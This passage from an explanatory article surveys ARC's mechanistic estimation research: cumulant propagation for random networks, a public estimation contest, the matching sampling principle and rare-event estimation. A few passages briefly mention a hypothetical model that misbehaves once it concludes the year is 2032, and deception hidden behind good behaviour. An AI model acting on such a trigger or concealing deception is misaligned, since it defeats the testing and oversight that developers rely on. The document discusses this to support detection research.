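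No highest-entropy distribution exists here, so we can't choose one as we did for the missing covariance. A Gaussian with a tiny chance of an enormous positive or negative value can match the known cumulants and have entropy arbitrarily close to a pure Gaussian's, while its sixth cumulant grows without limit. A highest-entropy distribution does exist for six different variables if the joint distribution of every five is known, but Christiano and colleagues do not know how to approximate its estimate in polynomial time.

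They also reject replacing negative estimates of squares with zero. Doing so assumes that the terms left out exactly cancel the terms included, and a simple version breaks the rule that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. Ignoring the covariances would avoid negative estimates, but it would discard real evidence. For example, if A, B, C and D have mean zero and Cov(A,B) = Cov(C,D) = 1, those covariances are a good reason to estimate E[ABCD] as 1 rather than 0. In 2022, their priority in formalizing the presumption of independence was to find an algorithm that uses such evidence without producing negative estimates of squares.

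## Estimating a random neural network's average output from its weights

Cumulant propagation has no error guarantee for circuits in general, but it should be accurate when the cumulants it sets to zero are small. Wu and colleagues prove that it is accurate, on average, for wide neural networks with random weights. Their algorithm estimates the mean output of such a network without running any input through it. If the network is wide enough, this takes less computation than sampling to the same accuracy.

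The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with n inputs and n outputs. Each of its L hidden layers multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and applies an activation function to each of the n results. Multiplying the last hidden layer's results by a final matrix gives the outputs. The network's width is n and its depth is L. Most of the experiments use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0).

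Wu and colleagues draw every weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. They then hold the weights fixed and estimate the mean of each output over inputs that are independent standard Gaussians. Most of the theory of wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. Here that average is zero, because each weight in the last matrix is as likely to be positive as negative, so it doesn't help estimate how far a particular network's mean output is from zero.

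The baseline is sampling. If the output of a single run has variance V, the average of N runs has a mean squared error of V/N. The paper divides every error by V, so N samples always score 1/N.

### The matrix step and the activation step

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K, one layer at a time. K = 1 covers the means, K = 2 adds the covariances, and K = 3 adds the third cumulants. The starting values are exact because the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and all their other cumulants are zero.

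Let Z = WX, where W is a matrix and X is the vector of the previous layer's activations. Cumulants are multilinear, so if X has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then Z has mean Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. For third cumulants, the program applies W once in each of the three positions. This step introduces no new error, but for cumulants of order k it takes about n^(k+1) operations.

The activation function φ then acts on each Zᵢ separately. For each neuron i, the program takes a Gaussian variable Y with the estimated mean and variance of Zᵢ, and computes the Hermite coefficients of φ for that Y. The coefficient c_k(i) equals the average of the kth derivative of φ at Y. For ReLU, c₁ is the probability that Y is positive. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so c₂ is the probability density of Y there. If the Z's are jointly Gaussian, the covariances after the activation step are

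Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = Σ c_k(i) c_k(j) Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)^k / k!, for k from 1 upwards.

Wu and colleagues credit this formula to Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024). The program keeps a limited number of terms in this sum and in the sums over diagrams for higher cumulants. With K = 2, it keeps only the k = 1 term for two different neurons.

### Two neurons by hand

For example, a network of width 2 might have a first matrix that gives Z₁ = x₁ and Z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Z₁ and Z₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. For each neuron, c₁ = 1/2 and c₂ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. After the ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.399. This value is exact because Z₁ and Z₂ are Gaussian. For the same reason, the algorithm makes no error on a network with only one hidden layer.

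In the covariance formula, the k = 1 term is 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.15 and the k = 2 term is 0.399² × 0.6²/2 = 0.029. Setting i = j gives the variance.

| Quantity | k = 1 only | k = 1 and 2 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of ReLU(Z₁) and ReLU(Z₂) | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.180 |
| Variance of ReLU(Z₁) | 0.250 | 0.330 | 0.341 |

When the means are zero, the ratio of the second term to the first is ρ/π, where ρ is the correlation between the two neurons. In a wide random network, ρ is typically about 1/√n for two different neurons, where n is the width. The second term is then about 2 per cent of the first at width 256, and this percentage falls as the width grows. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so for a variance the second term is 32 per cent of the first at any width, and truncating the series leaves an error that does not shrink as the width grows.

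The same problem affects every cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once. The remedy is to work with *power cumulants*, which are cumulants of powers of different neurons' activations. For example, the variance is E[φ(Zᵢ)²] − E[φ(Zᵢ)]², and under the Gaussian approximation each average is a one-dimensional integral with an exact formula for ReLU. In the example they give 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341. A third cumulant with a repeated neuron becomes

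κ(φᵢ, φᵢ, φⱼ) = Cov(φᵢ², φⱼ) − 2E[φᵢ]Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ),

where φᵢ is short for φ(Zᵢ). Both covariances on the right are between different neurons, so the program can expand φ² as well as φ and safely truncate both series.

When K is odd, the algorithm needs one more repair, because some cumulants of order K + 1 are too large to ignore. These are the cumulants in which the neurons come in pairs, such as κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ) for K = 3. The algorithm tracks only their total, which is accurate enough because the next matrix is random and mixes all the neurons in similar proportions. For K = 1, this total is the sum of the variances, which the mean propagation of Christiano and colleagues leaves out. When Wu and colleagues removed both repairs, the error no longer fell as the width grew, and the algorithm was not competitive with sampling.

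With K = 2, the program uses 0.341 for the variances and 0.150 for the covariance. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(u), where u = ReLU(Z₁) − ReLU(Z₂). The estimated variance of u is 0.341 + 0.341 − 0.300 = 0.382. Treating u as Gaussian gives an estimate of √0.382/√(2π), or 0.246, for the mean of ReLU(u), but the true mean is 0.178. Using the exact covariance would only lower the estimate to 0.227. The rest of the error comes from treating u as Gaussian, when it is exactly zero about 35 per cent of the time, whenever Z₁ and Z₂ are both negative. In a wide network, u would be a sum of hundreds of terms, so by the central limit theorem it would be much closer to Gaussian.

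At K = 2, this procedure cannot produce the negative variances that were a problem for Christiano and colleagues, because the k = 1 terms alone form a valid covariance matrix and substituting the exact variances only increases its diagonal entries. This argument does not hold for higher K.

### Two theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about the mean squared error. Both hold the depth fixed as the width grows and assume polynomial activation functions. The error is an average over random choices of the weights, so the estimate may be much worse for an occasional network. The user chooses a target ε² for the error. This target may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

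- The basic algorithm achieves an error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which is also what sampling takes.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a factorised version needs only time of order n/ε². This is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

Using cumulants up to order K gives an error of order 1/n^K. Sampling needs n^K runs to reach the same accuracy, and each run takes about n² operations.

| K | Mean squared error | Time for sampling | Basic algorithm | Factorised version |
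|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n³ | n² | n² |
| 2 | 1/n² | n⁴ | n³ | n³ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n³ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁶ | n⁵ | n⁴ |

The basic algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of n in every row, but the first theorem guarantees only that it matches sampling, because K must be a whole number. A target slightly below 1/n² requires K = 3, where the basic algorithm takes n⁴ time, about as much as sampling. The factorised version takes n³ time there, so it is still faster than sampling by a factor of n. It saves no time over the basic algorithm for K = 1 or 2, so the second theorem applies only to targets of order 1/n² or smaller. At width 256, sampling would need about 65,000 runs to reach an error of 1/n².

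The factorised version gives the same estimates as the basic one but stores the cumulants differently. There are n³ third cumulants, one for every choice of three neurons, but the program can build them from a few n × n matrices. 504aldo explains the origin of these matrices in *Everything we tried*, a write-up from the contest described below. Each ReLU layer creates some new third cumulants, and the program stores each layer's contribution separately and carries it through all the later weights. Deeper layers therefore have more contributions to update, so the number of operations grows with L² instead of L. For K = 3, the leading term changes from 7n⁴L/3 to 30n³L². At width 256 with four hidden layers, this reduces the count from about 40 billion to 8 billion. Judging by these terms alone, the factorised version would need more operations than the basic one beyond about 20 layers at this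 width.

Neither theorem gives the error's dependence on depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture, from a heuristic analysis, that the error is at most c_K(L/n)^K, where c_K depends only on K. In their experiments at width 256, the error did grow roughly in proportion to L^K once L was large. Sampling error does not grow with depth.

### Experiments on random networks

The experiments used widths from 4 to 256, two to twelve hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting. Wu and colleagues ran each network on 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion, to get the true means. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are additions and multiplications.

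At width 256, the factorised versions' advantage over sampling shrank as depth increased. With two hidden layers, they had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with the same number of operations. With four, they had 10 to 100 times less error in most settings, and over 100 times less in some. The best versions had less error than sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight layers, they had more error than sampling at K = 4. Replacing random inputs with a more evenly spread sequence, a technique called quasi-Monte Carlo, improved sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for the common activation functions GELU and tanh were similar to those for ReLU.

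The method does badly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, where tracking higher cumulants can make the estimate worse. On the same graphics processors, it still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but its advantage was generally smaller in running time than in operation counts. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to inefficient code, in which a small fraction of the operations takes up most of the running time. Their counts also exclude redundant work that a better program could avoid.

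The researchers tested the method on rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output is a small probability. The K = 3 estimate used about as many operations as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, the sampling estimate does worse than always guessing zero once the probability is below 1/5,695, because a single observed event makes it too high. At probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million, the relative error of the K = 3 estimate was still under 30 per cent. The K = 3 estimate remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. For still rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero.

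The comparison also shows that the third cumulant helps to predict the tail. One baseline used the samples to estimate the mean and variance of the threshold function's input, then computed the probability from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. A second baseline, which also estimated the third cumulant from the samples, did better. The full algorithm, which deduces all three from the weights, did better still, so at this budget calculating the third cumulant was more accurate than sampling it.

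The estimate is a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent can train a network on it. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 this way to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They treated the pair as one larger network with the same input in both halves. The K = 2 estimates of its output means and covariances then give the average squared difference between teacher and student. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on random samples. This may be because the student's weights stop being random as it trains, or because the estimate has the same kind of error at every step, while sampling errors vary and tend to cancel.

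### Trained weights and other open cases

The first of those explanations is the method's most important limit. The method treats the weights as unstructured, but training selects weights for their effect on the output. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's summary of the paper, acknowledges that the methods must handle trained networks to be of practical use.

The proofs do not cover ReLU because it is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect that more work would extend them to general activation functions. It is also unknown whether any such method can match sampling as the depth tends to infinity, or as the target error tends to zero for a network of fixed width. The algorithm also requires a formula for the input distribution, and real training data is usually a collection of examples with no formula.

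### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

On 28 May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest to find better algorithms for the same problem. Each entry is a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates each neuron's mean activation within a fixed budget of operations. Its score is the mean squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget used (subject to a minimum share), so lower scores are better. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. The organisers wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

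The Phase 1 results did not support this. The networks had width 256 and 32 layers, far deeper for their width than those in the paper's successful experiments. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One example, from skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), replaced the random inputs with a fixed set that covers all directions evenly. It scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, 4.2 times better than the ordinary sampling reference of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

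The mechanistic entry described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, 2.5 times worse than that reference, but it greatly improved on the original algorithm. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that its error was 77 per cent lower than that of the factorised K = 3 version in the team's tests on 30 networks. The team also found that the K = 3 error grew with depth like L^2.69 and the K = 4 error like L^4.13, close to the conjectured exponents of 3 and 4. The team's best-scoring entry combined sampling with a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer, which it used to correct the samples. This correction reduced the final error by 17.6 per cent.

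These are contestants' own figures for public test networks, and AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the entries on private networks when Phase 2 opened. The write-ups are also a selected sample. According to the first version of the census, one contestant found 864 submissions that scored better than his, nearly all undocumented.

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers, saying they wanted to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This lowers L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which should reduce the K = 3 error by a factor of about 500 according to the conjectured formula. Public scores from September fit this prediction. 504aldo, in about tenth place, used the factorised K = 3 method and scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 200 times better than the 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ that the write-up gives for pure sampling.

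The paper's version would have used 3.7 times the computation budget. With the help of exact algebra, 504aldo reduced this to about half the budget. 504aldo then halved the error by adding an approximate fourth cumulant, and later reduced the computation again by compressing the contributions of older layers. The approximate fourth cumulant uses constants fitted to eight of the public networks, so the entry's estimates are not derived from the weights alone. 504aldo states that a language model wrote all of the code. The leading entries were more accurate and used less computation, but their methods were unpublished. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, and its final ranking will use networks that no contestant has seen.

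## Comparing mechanistic estimates with sampling

The contest uses sampling as its reference because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted sampling as a general benchmark in 2025. Until then, according to Eric Neyman of ARC, the organisation had no standard for deciding when a mechanistic estimate was good enough. It now aims for mechanistic estimates that are at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. The conjecture that such estimates exist is called the matching sampling principle.

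### The matching sampling principle

Let f be a function with parameters θ, such as a neural network with its weights. Let X be its average output over random inputs and V the variance of a single output, so that sampling with m runs has a mean squared error of V/m. In Neyman's first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has advice π no longer than θ (up to a constant factor), such that G(X | π) meets three conditions for every m:

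- It takes about as long as m runs of f, or less.
- Its squared error is at most V/m.
- It is mechanistic.

This version fails because the advice π can state the value of X for the estimator G to copy. The revised version gives f a second input, the context c, and X becomes the average output for a given c. The advice must be the same for all contexts, and a context of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so the advice is too short to list the answers. Neyman requires the error to match that of sampling only on average over random contexts, not in every context, because c could encode any program and the advice would contain nothing about it.

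The advice π is of little use if nobody can find it, so a further version pairs each training algorithm with an explaining algorithm, which receives the same random choices and produces π in about the time training takes.

| Form | Parameters θ | Advice π | Error averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | None, because the random weights are part of c | None | Contexts |
| With advice | Any, including the worst case | Any short string | Contexts |
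| "Train and explain" | Whatever a training algorithm produces | Computed alongside training | Contexts and training runs |

The algorithm for wide random networks is an example of the average-case form. For other architectures, even this form is a strong claim. Suppose c encodes a random program with a time limit. Each program has a fixed positive probability, so the average error can shrink to zero only if the error shrinks to zero for every program. The estimator would therefore have to find any structure in each program without help.

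Neyman believes the principle because he thinks structure must explain any gap between a default estimate and the truth that is too large to be due to chance. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 for 49 per cent of inputs when the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 50 per cent. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. The cause might be that several gates share inputs, which the advice can include. Or it might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. In that case, the advice is that only ten bits matter, and the estimator runs all 1,024 cases.

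If the budget allows only 512 runs, the estimator uses 1/2 as the estimate for each of the other 512 cases. If the outputs are like fair coin flips, its mean squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for sampling. Because the advantage can be this modest, the principle is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. Neyman expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

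ARC researchers have also stated stronger versions. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can match *any* estimation procedure if it has access to the training history. They call this bold because it implies that you could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. *Returning to ARC* conjectures that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with computation than the best empirical method does.

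### The Liouville function up to 2³⁰

The earlier example of scoring numbers by their prime factors comes from Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center. The scores are the values of the Liouville function, λ. Suppose we evaluate λ at m = 10,000 random numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, and the scores add up to 100. The sampler divides this sum by m and estimates 0.01, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by 2³⁰ and estimates about 0.00000009.

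Sampling relies on the tried numbers being representative, which random selection makes likely whatever λ is. The mechanistic estimate relies instead on the presumption that the scores average zero and are uncorrelated. If λ behaves like a series of fair coin flips, the true average is typically about 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003, away from zero. The mechanistic estimate is then off by about that much, while the sampling estimate is off by about 0.01. Almost all of this advantage comes from the default guess of zero, because the 10,000 evaluations cover only a tiny part of the billion numbers.

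If some unnoticed structure made the true average 0.01, the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero until m was a sizeable fraction of 2³⁰, but sampling would be more accurate once m exceeded about 10,000. In general, sampling is more accurate than a mistaken estimate of zero when m is larger than one over the square of the true average.

Mathematicians have proved that the average of λ tends to zero. The Riemann hypothesis would keep the sum of the first N scores to roughly √N, which is enough for this estimate. Winer writes that the absence of correlation would follow from the same hypothesis, but correlations between neighbouring scores are the subject of a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla. Winer claims that if the scores are correlated, some heuristic argument would reveal it and could serve as advice. He does not claim that anyone will prove them uncorrelated.

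### Products of random functions

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) applies the average-case form to quantities that are averages of a product, F(c₁, x) × … × F(c_k, x). The cᵢ are random but known, and the average is over x. Three problems have this form:

- the probability that a random point lies in all of k random half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a plane through the origin;
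- the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, with one factor for each clause;
- the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to choose a 1 from every row with no two in the same column.

The method multiplies the factors one at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the product so far with a simpler function, because the exact product would soon become too complicated to store. The remaining factors come from a known distribution, so one can calculate which features of the current function are likely to affect the final average and discard the rest. For half-spaces, the features worth keeping are the low-degree polynomials.

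The defining directions of two random half-spaces in 100 dimensions have a typical correlation of ρ = 0.1. At that correlation, the probability that a point lies in both half-spaces is 0.26594. The mechanistic estimate that keeps only polynomials of degree 1 is 1/4 + ρ/(2π), or 0.26592. The method uses degree 1 when it has a budget equal to that of 100 samples, and sampling with 100 points has a typical error of 0.044.

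For half-spaces and 3-SAT, the methods roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind sampling for permanents of zero-one matrices. Permanents of random ±1 matrices are easy because the terms are uncorrelated and the Liouville method is enough. The successes depend on symmetry in the random factors. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from an arbitrary Gaussian distribution, or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm.

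### Small trained networks

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes attempts by Zihao Chen, George Robinson, David Matolcsi and others to deduce such networks' accuracy from their weights. They spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of random numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

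| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

For two numbers, x₀ and x₁, one can build a perfect network by hand. After the first number, one neuron holds the positive part of x₀ and the other its negative part. After the second, they hold the positive and negative parts of x₁ − x₀. The sign of this difference gives the answer. The trained network comes close to this. Its output is a different linear function of x₀ and x₁ in each of six regions of the plane. In four regions the sign is always right. In the other two, the output is nearly proportional to x₀ − x₁, but the two coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network is therefore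 wrong only in thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁. The angle of these wedges gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. For the 432-parameter network, they identified what five of the 16 neurons do. One of these neurons, for example, approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the most recent one. These findings helped them build by hand a network that is 99 per cent accurate, but they could not account for most of the other neurons or control the errors in their approximations.

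The researchers mainly measured success by mean squared error for a given amount of computation. Because a single estimate may be close by luck, they added noise to the weights and averaged the error over many altered networks. They also used surprise accounting, a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete. By that test, they consider the 10-parameter network fully understood and the 32-parameter network more or less so. ARC would regard matching sampling on the 432-parameter network as a major breakthrough. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still describes this as surprisingly difficult for models of this size.

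### Rare events

Sampling is least useful for rare events. If an event has a small probability p, an estimate from m random runs has a typical error of √(p/m). Estimating p to within 10 per cent therefore takes about 100/p runs, or 100 billion if p is one in a billion.

Mean squared error hides the problem, because always guessing zero beats sampling once p is below about 1/m. Guessing zero also beat sampling in the tests on random networks for this reason. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens for a single combination. Guessing that a random combination has zero chance of opening it is very accurate and requires no work. For such small p, a guess of zero also meets the accuracy condition of the matching sampling principle, so the principle guarantees nothing useful about such events. For these events, ARC hopes for estimators that do much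 better than the principle guarantees.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates why such small probabilities matter with the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they can randomise the details they cannot guess, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the newspapers is convincing. If an estimator could detect the tiny probability of bad behaviour, developers could train the model to reduce that probability without finding a newspaper that triggers the behaviour.

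In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. Each input was a sequence of independently chosen tokens (words or parts of words), and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. The target probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. The methods were limited to roughly 100,000 runs of the model, while the researchers used about a billion to find the true values.

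Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the change. If a token has probability 1/1,000 in the original inputs and 1/2 in the new ones, each success that contains it counts for 1/500. The new inputs may cover only a small fraction of the ways the event can happen. Both methods used the model's gradients to choose tokens.

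The other group of methods extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The best of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the last hidden layer's activations on each run into a component along one direction and a remainder. It treats the two parts as independent and combines every component with every remainder. This turns 100,000 runs into ten billion artificial cases, which a sorting method can count without listing them all.

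Importance sampling gave the best results, and both groups of methods beat naive sampling. Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss suited to small probabilities, because squared error would have favoured a guess of zero. The result counted against the hope that looking inside a model gives better estimates, though Hilton notes that the extrapolation methods used only the last layer. ARC then turned to theory and simpler cases, starting with half-spaces and random networks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to language models and identifies a weakness in quadratic logit decomposition. The method ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated, but if the activations are not Gaussian, the parts can still be dependent, which biases the estimate.

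### An undefined term, real data and trained weights

Sampling satisfies the principle's conditions on time and error, so the claim depends on the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic. Hilton says ARC's researchers can classify most cases with confidence, but admits outsiders have no formal definition to check those classifications against. Neyman's rule of thumb, that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling, would wrongly exclude the Liouville estimator when it uses randomly chosen numbers.

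Another difficulty is that we have no formula for real inputs. One could train a second network to turn random noise into realistic inputs, and treat the two networks as a single function. But the second network also learns from real data, so its behaviour needs explaining too. Winer prefers to learn the input distribution from examples and use mechanistic reasoning only for the model. He argues that training may have selected the model's weights to fool us, whereas nothing has selected nature's parameters to do so unless someone has poisoned the data.

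Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean that is 0 but unknown to us, and we want the probability that an input exceeds 3. If we estimate it as the fraction of T examples that exceed 3, the mean squared error is about 0.00135/T. If we instead use the examples to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability from the Gaussian formula, the error is about 0.00002/T, roughly 69 times smaller. But if the real distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the second estimate stays wrong no matter how many examples we collect. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on such problems.

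Most successes so far are on networks with random weights. In 2025 ARC was also working on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the largest cumulants may not be the low-order ones. Its partial solution supplies the network's polynomial coefficients as advice. Winer says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which advice describes structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. After leaving ARC, Matolcsi wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that he would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks trained on different tasks. *AlgZoo* analyses three networks, largely by hand, and all three perform the same task.

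### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi's main criticism is about how an automated search should divide its effort. In the plan he describes, an algorithm with limited resources builds an explanation as the model trains, guided by a score for how well the explanation accounts for the important behaviour. Some behaviour has no explanation inside the model. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. The search can accept this as a brute fact, but if it also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, it would miss any deception behind the good behaviour.

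Many facts lie between these extremes. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A score that rewards deeper explanations could make the search use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never find the facts that matter for safety. Matolcsi saw no way to define a score that avoids this problem and still makes the search uncover deception.

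In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied in the comments that the plan no longer needs such a score. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. The advice π is about as large as the model and describes the structure that training has put into it. The same π is used for every question X, though a very specific question may need some extra advice. π leaves out unstructured details, which the estimator works out as m grows. In the circuit that depends on ten bits, for example, π would identify those bits, and a larger m would let the estimator run more of the 1,024 cases.

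ARC also no longer allows brute facts about pure computation. It had considered treating the value of a queen in chess as one, but now expects an estimator to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than playing out games would.

This answer removes the score that Matolcsi objected to, but it requires π to capture all of the model's learned structure, which is a more ambitious goal. According to the reply, there is also still an allocation question about which facts about the training data to model. The proposed solution is to learn whatever facts are needed to predict the model's training loss, but ARC has not yet tested this. Matolcsi's example of falling apples and the Moon's orbit involves facts about the world that a model learns from data, so the reply does not settle it.

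## Combining arguments without contradiction

An estimator has to turn conflicting arguments into one number, and its estimates for different quantities should also fit together. Christiano and colleagues proposed six conditions:

- Constants: G(c | π) = c for any number c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π).
- Respect for proofs: any proof that X ≥ 0 can become an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
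- Irrelevant arguments: an argument with no bearing on X does not change the estimate of X.
- Repetition and order: repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- Presumption of independence: if no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They did not formally define "irrelevant" or "related". The first condition covers only numbers that are written out, so G(2 × 2 | π) need not be 4 until π includes an argument showing that 2 × 2 = 4. If X and Y are provably equal, then X − Y and Y − X are both provably at least 0, so linearity and respect for proofs together imply that X and Y get the same estimate.

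Estimators that break each condition are easy to find. One that always returns 0 breaks the first but satisfies the other five. The estimator that returns the midpoint of the tightest proven bounds is not linear, which is why its estimates for the four combinations of two bits added up to 2 instead of 1. Cumulant propagation can give a negative estimate for a square, so it does not respect proofs, but Christiano and colleagues report that it meets the other conditions.

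An estimator could also average the estimates from each argument. If one argument gives 0.9 and an irrelevant one leaves the default of 0.5, the average is 0.7, so the irrelevant argument changes the estimate. Repeating the first argument then raises the average to 0.77. Finally, an estimator could presume that events overlap as much as possible, so that P(A and B) is the smaller of P(A) and P(B). For numbers near one million, this presumption gives one in 14 as the share that start a twin prime pair, while the presumption of independence gives one in 191.

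### Why more arguments can make an estimate worse

A further valid argument can move even an ideal estimator's estimate away from the truth, so a seventh condition forbidding this would be too strong. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no known reason to favour either sign, so that the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof increases the error from 1 to 2. The proof reduces the error for the other three combinations of B and C, and the mean squared error over all four falls from 3 to 2.

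Someone who selects which arguments to present can distort the estimate much more. The sum of 10,000 such signs is typically within about 100 of zero. If they prove the value of every positive sign and leave out the rest, the estimate rises to about 5,000, although every proof is valid.

For some infinite sums, the estimate may never settle. Suppose X is the sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) over x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each f(x) is +1 or −1 and the signs look random. The variance of X is about 3.6, so X is probably within 4 of zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and pointing out about 150,000 of them is enough to push the estimate above 100. An opponent can then bring it below −100 by pointing out negative terms, and the two sides can continue like this forever.

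Giving both sides equal time does not solve the problem. Suppose instead that f(x) is 2 for a third of the numbers and −1 for the rest, so that it still averages zero. In each turn, one debater presents the next term with a 2 and the other the next term with a −1. The 2s are rarer, so the kth one is near x = 3k, while the kth −1 is near x = 1.5k. Together the two terms add

2/(3k)^(2/3) − 1/(1.5k)^(2/3) ≈ 0.2/k^(2/3),

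which is always positive. After a million turns each, the estimate is about 60 and still rising, although X is typically within about 3 of zero. Proven bounds do not help either. If we cap X at 1 and −1, selected arguments can still move the estimate back and forth between values near the two limits.

To allow for selection, an estimator would need beliefs about how someone chose the arguments, and the definition gives it no such information. Christiano and colleagues think that estimates fail to converge only for badly behaved quantities like these. Their main goal is for each convincing informal argument to have a formal version that keeps the estimate near the informal answer, whatever misleading arguments accompany it. This would be impossible if selected arguments could prevent convergence for arbitrary quantities. They planned to test candidate estimators on a private set of examples,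 because a designer could build the answers to a published list into the estimator.

### Two estimates for the weight of Hamiltonian cycles

Arguments can be hard to combine even when nobody is trying to mislead. Suppose a graph has n vertices and a weighted edge from each vertex to every other. A Hamiltonian cycle visits every vertex once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of its edges' weights. The task is to estimate the total weight of all (n − 1)! such cycles. Even deciding whether any cycle has non-zero weight is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

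The default estimate treats a cycle as n random edges. If W is the average weight of an edge, it is

S₀ = (n − 1)! Wⁿ.

A cycle leaves each vertex exactly once, so we can replace Wⁿ with the product of the average weights of the edges leaving each vertex. This gives an estimate S_out. A cycle also enters each vertex exactly once, so a similar argument with incoming edges gives a second estimate, S_in.

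To combine both arguments, Christiano and colleagues imagine drawing n edges at random, each with probability proportional to its weight. They presume that whether the edges leave every vertex once is independent of whether they enter every vertex once. The first condition multiplies the default estimate, S₀, by S_out/S₀ and the second multiplies it by S_in/S₀, so the combined estimate is S_in × S_out/S₀. The paper's printed formula has an extra factor of (n − 1)!, which gives the wrong answer when all the weights are equal.

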